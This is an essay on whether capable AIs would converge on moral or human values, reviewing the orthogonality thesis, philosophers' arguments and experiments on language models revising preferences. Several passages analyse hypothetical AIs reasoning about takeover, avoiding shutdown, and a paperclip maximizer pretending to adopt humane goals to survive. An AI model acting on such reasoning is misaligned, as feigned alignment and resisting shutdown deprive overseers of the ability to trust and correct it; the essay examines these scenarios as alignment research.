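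Agents treat beliefs and goals differently. Imagine an agent that thinks the sky is probably green but might be blue. It wouldn't make itself believe that the sky is blue, since it expects that to be false. But it has good reason to check with a sensor and believe the result, because this will make its beliefs more accurate whichever color the sky is. An agent that wants paperclips has no similar reason to make its goal depend on a sensor reading or an argument, because it expects that doing so would lead to fewer paperclips.

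A realist who thinks there are reasons to have some ends rather than others can object that this argument begs the question. Arbital shows that wanting paperclips gives the maximizer no reason to let anything correct that desire, but it doesn't follow that the maximizer has no such reason. Perhaps the fact that suffering is bad gives every agent a reason to care about it, whatever the agent wants. If so, the maximizer is ignoring a reason, much as someone who refuses to look at the sky ignores evidence.

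Arbital's answer would beg the question if it were meant to show that such reasons don't exist. But orthogonality requires only that an agent can ignore them without becoming less capable. Arithmetic errors interfere with almost any goal. A paperclip maximizer that thinks two spools of wire plus two spools make five will plan around a spool it doesn't have and make fewer paperclips. But it need not make any fewer if it overlooks the fact that suffering is bad, because that error may interfere only with being moral.

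The realist could reply that many mathematical truths are useless too, and that a powerful mind could still find them. That seems right, and it gives the discovery claim some support if moral and mathematical knowledge come from the same general ability, as Huemer believes. But it doesn't support the motivation claim. A mathematician can prove a theorem about prime numbers without wanting there to be more primes, and an AI might similarly know what is good without wanting more of it.

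### Does understanding agony mean wanting it to stop?

The philosopher David Pearce gave one of the most direct defenses of something like the motivation claim in an online exchange with Yudkowsky. He argued that anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture hasn't understood it. In his view, a paperclip maximizer that had never felt anything would be ignorant of a basic feature of the world. If it learned what agony and bliss feel like, it might revise its goal, and perhaps even trade all its paperclips for more bliss. Pearce thinks psychopaths are ignorant in a similar way, because they don't see that they only seem to be the center of the universe from their own perspective.

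Yudkowsky replied that an AI could model and predict agony perfectly without being moved by it. The AI could know how pain works in the brain, what people will do to escape it, and why they write papers calling it indescribable. He also argued that if understanding a mind requires sharing its motives, then no human understands a paperclip maximizer, since anyone who did would feel compelled to make paperclips.

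One participant objected that prediction may not be enough for full understanding. The AI might know that an injury makes an animal cry out without knowing that the injury hurts. Perhaps no amount of modeling reveals what pain feels like, but an AI without that knowledge could still manipulate people and build factories. Pearce's argument works only if lacking that knowledge makes the AI less capable, and the exchange gives little reason to think it would.

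Another participant supposed that the AI understands people by simulating them in such detail that the simulations really suffer. Part of the AI would then contain agony, but the AI as a whole would act as before unless the simulations controlled its plans. The participant compared this to painting "suffering is wrong" on a thrown rock, which wouldn't change the rock's path.

Street also discusses pain, one of the most tempting cases for realism. She notes that some patients, after certain drugs or operations, report the same sensation as before but say it no longer bothers them. If "pain" means the sensation alone, a mind can have it without wanting it to stop. If "pain" includes an immediate urge to make the sensation stop, then anyone in pain has that urge, but the pain's badness depends partly on the sufferer's own attitude. A realist can accept this by saying moral truths need only be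 independent of beliefs and judgments, not of felt reactions.

That may be enough to defend realism about pain, but it explains only why a creature in agony wants its own agony to end. Pearce also needs a reason for the creature to end the agony of others, so he adds that favoring oneself is a kind of illusion. But an AI that maximizes paperclips could fully accept that its own viewpoint isn't special and conclude only that nobody's pain affects the number of paperclips.

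### Must moral knowledge move everyone who has it?

Yudkowsky uses the term "universalist moral internalism" for the view that what is right must motivate any mind that understands it. According to Arbital, most philosophers who call themselves internalists hold a weaker view, that when people call an action right, part of what they are saying is that it motivates them. This weaker view is about people who make moral judgments, so it is consistent with a paperclip maximizer that predicts what humans will call right but never judges anything right itself. Only the universalist version conflicts with the orthogonality thesis.

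Arbital lists six ways to resolve the conflict. One can:

- look for a hidden flaw in the reasoning about paperclip maximizers;
- refuse to call the maximizer intelligent, even if it can enclose a star to capture its energy;
- deny that it truly understands morality, however well it predicts what people say and think about it;
- reject orthogonality, and hold that the maximizer's mind must be defective in a way that makes it less capable;
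- accept nihilism, on the ground that a true moral argument must compel everyone and none compels the maximizer;
- give up universalist internalism.

Refusing to call the maximizer intelligent changes only the label, since it would be just as dangerous. Another reply, which is roughly Pearce's position, is that the maximizer lacks understanding, but this doesn't make it less dangerous either unless the lack also limits what it can do. Nihilism gives up morality to keep the demand that moral arguments compel everyone, though that demand is much less plausible than morality. Arbital adds that nihilism undermines itself, because the maximizer doesn't care whether its own goal is compelling to everyone.

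Rejecting orthogonality is the most interesting option for a realist because it implies something about what AIs can do: a mind indifferent to moral truth would eventually fall behind in science, engineering or planning. A realist who can't say where it would fall behind has good reason to give up universalist internalism instead. This is a smaller concession than it may seem, since a moral truth remains true even if someone knows it and ignores it.

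## Could other minds come to share human values without moral truth?

An AI could come to share human values even if there are no independent moral truths. Convergence is the claim that different agents would arrive at similar values if they reflected well enough. This could happen if being rational requires certain ends, or if only a few goals can survive in a very powerful mind. A more modest possibility is that AIs trained on human writing will pick up human values, along with human ways of revising them.

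### Does rationality require certain ends?

The philosopher Michael Smith defended a strong version of convergence in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. As he explains in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he held that people have reason to do what they would want to do if their desires were immune to reasoned criticism. Such people would make no mistakes about how to get what they want, and their desires would be coherent. But two people could meet these conditions and still want very different things. Smith therefore added that desires give people reasons only if every possible fully rational agent would share them. If everyone alive wanted only pleasure, that would be an accident, since other possible creatures might want something else. On this view, moral facts wouldn't exist without this agreement.

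Smith allowed for differences in taste. A beer drinker and a wine drinker can agree that each should order what they like. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999), David Sobel replies that rational agents would then have to agree about which preferences are mere tastes. He borrows a test from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Someone who dislikes spinach is willing to eat it if they come to like it, but someone who opposes cruelty wants not to be cruel even if they come to enjoy it. Gibbard calls the second kind of preference an ideal. By this test, the paperclip maximizer has an ideal, because it wants paperclips to exist even in a future where it no longer cares about them. Smith would have to show that reasoning alone would make it give up that ideal.

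Smith's main evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. Sobel answers that many of these arguments were bad, or their audience was in no position to object. The people who came to agree also usually shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing. Smith would need cases in which good reasoning led people from radically different cultures to agree, and even those would involve only humans.

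Smith now calls his attempt to establish convergence a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who carefully consider each other's arguments. One ends up a utilitarian, who wants the best total outcome, and the other a contractualist, who wants rules that people could justify to each other. Smith could not say which of them started from better premises without already knowing what ideal reasoners want.

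Smith's new argument starts from the idea that agents learn about the world and act to satisfy their desires. Some are better at this than others, just as some parasites are better than others at living off a host. An agent whose desires are merely coherent may fail to satisfy them, because he may later want something different and undo his own work, or other agents may get in his way. Smith concludes that ideal agents would want everyone to be able to learn and to satisfy their desires, and would want not to interfere with anyone. In a world of such agents, each could reliably do what he had most reason to do.

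A paperclip maximizer could accept all of this and still have no wish to be an ideal agent, just as people have no wish to be good parasites. It would benefit if other agents wanted not to interfere with it, but it would need to share that desire only if doing so led to more paperclips. Smith objects that an agent strong enough to dominate the others would depend on staying strong for its success. That is true, but it gives the maximizer a reason to become stronger rather than a reason to become kinder.

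Christine Korsgaard, in her 1992 lectures *The Sources of Normativity*, starts instead from how people make decisions. Someone who notices a desire can step back and ask whether to act on it. To answer, they need a reason, and Korsgaard thinks reasons come from a person's "practical identity", a description under which they value themselves, such as friend, parent or citizen. If they ask why these roles matter, they will see that human beings need some such identity to act at all. She concludes that anyone who acts for a reason must value their own humanity. Her example is a person who argues that people need ties to a particular community. In making that argument, he speaks on behalf of all human beings and not only his own community.

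The paperclip maximizer doesn't take the first step. It can examine its own desires, but only to work out which changes to them would lead to more paperclips, and it can do that without a view about who it is. Korsgaard might say that such a machine doesn't really act, but that wouldn't help. A 2015 post on Oxford University Press's blog suggests that even if rational agents with conscious goals and values do converge, a machine might be superb at achieving its goals without being an agent of that kind.

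Korsgaard's argument is more promising for an AI that reflects as humans do. If she is right, such an AI would have to value its own capacity to act for reasons, but it would need a further argument to value that capacity in everyone else. De Maagt, in *Korsgaard's Other Argument for Interpersonal Morality* (2018), agrees with critics who reject her best-known argument for this step, but finds a different one elsewhere in her work. Without such an argument, an AI could value itself as the source of its own reasons and treat people as obstacles. Korsgaard herself thinks alien scientists would share our concepts of "right" and "good", because they too have to decide what to believe and do, but they might have different ideas about what is right and good.

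### Would an AI that could take over question its goal?

Müller and Cannon argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that the usual warnings about AI takeover already assume an AI that can reflect on its goals. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at reaching a given goal, but think an AI would need general intelligence to take over, including the ability to step outside a task. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

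They then imagine a vastly improved Go program. In the usual story, it can work out that it won't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it supposedly can't think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They ask why a program that can reason about things so far outside the game would stop before questioning its own goal.

The metapreference reply applies here too. The program thinks about being turned off because this affects whether it wins. It could also think about whether some things matter more than Go, but it would have no reason to act on the answer unless it already cared about something besides winning. So a defender of orthogonality doesn't have to claim that there are thoughts the program can't have.

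Müller and Cannon point out that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This shows some intelligent agents do so, but orthogonality requires only that some possible one doesn't. The dispute is also partly about the word "intelligence", and Armstrong suggests that "efficiency" would be a better term in the thesis.

Still, Müller and Cannon's argument exposes a gap in the case for expecting a takeover. The orthogonality thesis doesn't show that the AIs people build will have one fixed goal that directs all their thinking. An AI that rethinks its plans as freely as a general might also rethink its goal, but the new goal wouldn't necessarily be good for humans. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might accept them, although they don't advocate this view.

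### Are there fewer stable goals than there seem to be?

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis already rule out circular preferences. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a cent to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It then has A again, as it did at the start, but has lost three cents.

In a 2016 comment on Arbital's entry about orthogonality, Anton Geraschenko asks why other goals shouldn't also turn out to be impossible for powerful minds. If the thesis covers every goal we can't currently rule out, he thinks it is probably false. If it covers only the goals that powerful minds can have, it is true by definition and therefore uninformative. He compares arguing from the huge number of possible minds to arguing that, with so many whole numbers, at least one must have two different prime factorizations.

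Yudkowsky replied that this argument was only a first step, meant to counter the idea that all AIs must want some particular thing. He added that the Gandhi argument, on which agents protect their present goals, doesn't support circular preferences. This seems right, because an agent with circular preferences loses money by its own standards, while a paperclip maximizer loses nothing by its own standards by wanting paperclips. But Geraschenko made the good point that the Gandhi argument shows only that agents will try to keep their goals, not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so.

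Even if he is right that many more goals are impossible, the remaining ones need not be humane. If an agent compares 10 possible outcomes and prefers one in every pair, there are 45 pairs and therefore 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible sets of preferences. Only 10!, or about 3.6 million, of these contain no cycles. A ban on cycles thus leaves only about one set in 10 million, yet each outcome still comes first in exactly a tenth of the remaining sets.

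Other limits could favor some goals over others. In the comments on Arbital's entry, Paul Christiano objected to the 99 percent confidence Yudkowsky and others had in the orthogonality thesis. Christiano took the thesis to mean that an agent with any goal could be about as efficient as any other agent. He thought 99 percent was much too high even for the weaker claim that such an agent could be half as efficient.

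One of his reasons was that a powerful AI might contain many internal processes, some of which would tend to spread at the expense of its goal. An AI that cared only about expanding its own influence might be able to let this happen, while an AI with another goal would have to work to prevent it. Another reason was that an AI might have to build some of its goal into its everyday behavior, which would take more effort if the goal was complicated. Both problems would favor simple or selfish goals over human values.

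Christiano didn't expect the handicap to be catastrophic. In a toy model, he imagined two projects racing to take over the world, with random differences in productivity, typically about a factor of two. A project with a 5 percent handicap would still have about a 48 percent chance of being more productive. So orthogonality could fail in a way that puts human values at a disadvantage but has little effect on who wins.

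An AI might also change its goal because of how other agents treat it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical paperclip maximizer whose programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe, and they would probably realize this. So it rewrites itself to care about their wishes as much as paperclips. Later it adds the flourishing of humanity to its goals and makes its code easier to read so that people can check this. As a result, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

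This may be the most plausible account of how an AI could reason its way from a paperclip goal to a humane one. It is also consistent with the metapreference reply, since the AI makes the first change only because it expects more paperclips. But the account works only if humans are a real threat and are hard to fool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI would make a billion paperclips if it survived with its goal intact, and 500 million if it survived with the new goal. If it has a 10 percent chance of surviving without the change and a 90 percent chance with it, the change raises its expected output from 100 million to 450 million. But if it had a 60 percent chance of surviving by only pretending to change, it would pretend, because its expected output would then be 600 million.

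The same reasoning could also lead an AI to adopt unpleasant goals. It might make itself vengeful to deter attacks, or make itself hate any deal that gives it less than 80 percent of what is at stake. In one example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximizer that expects to meet enemies makes itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of having more paperclips.

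Miller and colleagues expect the pressure on AIs to change their goals to be greatest where many equally advanced AIs compete and those that fall slightly behind die. Each AI would then give up nearly all of its original goal for whatever goal best helped it survive, and their goals might converge almost completely. But an AI that started with humane values would lose them, just as a paperclip maximizer would lose its goal. Miller and colleagues accept that an AI much more powerful than everyone around it would have no need to change, so a paperclip maximizer is still possible.

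### Could language models inherit human standards?

The AIs people build are not a random sample of possible minds. A language model first learns to predict huge amounts of text, much of it written by people, including moral arguments, apologies, and accounts of people who changed their minds. To predict this text well, the model has to learn a good deal about which considerations people find persuasive. It might acquire human metapreferences this way without anyone having to write them down. This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, under which AIs with human values are also possible. In that case, Yudkowsky's reply would be correct about arbitrary AIs but would give little reason to worry about the ones people build.

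However, a model can represent a standard without following it. A novelist can write a convincing torturer without wanting to hurt anyone, and a con man may know exactly what his victims consider fair. Human writing also includes both defenses of slavery and attacks on it, and a good predictor has to be able to continue either. Developers then train the model to behave in particular ways, which may cause some human standards to guide its behavior or may mostly teach it how a well-behaved assistant talks. One way to tell the difference is to see what the model does when a standard conflicts with another goal it has learned. A model guided by fairness would give up that goal once it recognized that pursuing it was unfair, even if it expected nobody to check.

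Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, provide some early evidence about whether models want to revise their preferences. They drew six cards at random from Dominion, a game in which players choose cards to add to their decks, and asked a model which card it would rather have from each pair. They then showed the model a cycle in its answers and asked whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove the cycle. They repeated this with 50 sets of cards and six versions of the question, some of which asked whether the model wanted to keep the cycle.

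GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers showed GPT-4 a cycle, it chose to remove the cycle every time in all six versions of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept it. Lack of skill at the game probably doesn't explain the cycles. On four pairs in which one card is strictly better, GPT-4 chose correctly all 100 times on each pair. GPT-3.5-turbo did the same on three pairs and chose correctly 89 times out of 100 on the fourth.

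In another experiment, the researchers gave the models quadratic equations that don't factor neatly and told them to begin by factoring. To solve them, a model had to abandon factoring and use the quadratic formula. The researchers periodically interrupted to ask whether it should change its approach. GPT-4 became noticeably more likely to say yes shortly before it actually changed, and GPT-3.5-turbo did not. This result is shakier, because differently worded questions gave quite different answers and the researchers had no good way to choose among them. In a third experiment, the models had to find the best of three levers with random payouts. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but the researchers found no clear trend among the more capable models.

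The equations matter because of a worry similar to Müller and Cannon's argument. A capable AI has to notice when a plan is failing and reconsider it, and if it learns to do this very generally, it may eventually reconsider the values its developers gave it. Müller and Cannon treat this ability as a reason to doubt that an AI would keep a terrible goal, while Lucassen and colleagues worry that an AI that seems well behaved might drop its good values once it examined them.

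Their results fit either view, because a preference for consistency doesn't show which way a model's values would move. The preferences tested were about how to win a card game, not about final goals. The evidence of a wish to change comes only from the models' own statements, which may repeat the common human opinion that preferences should be consistent. Both models are also far weaker than the best models of 2026.

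None of these experiments directly tests whether reflection leads a model toward humane values. To test this, researchers could train copies of one model to have different final goals, some very strange. They could then let each copy reflect at length and choose the training for its successor, and see whether the successors became more alike. The copies would need to believe that their choices had real effects, since otherwise they might just say what people wanted to hear. If the successors all ended up with humane values, that would be good news about AIs that learn from human writing, but only weak evidence about AIs that don't.
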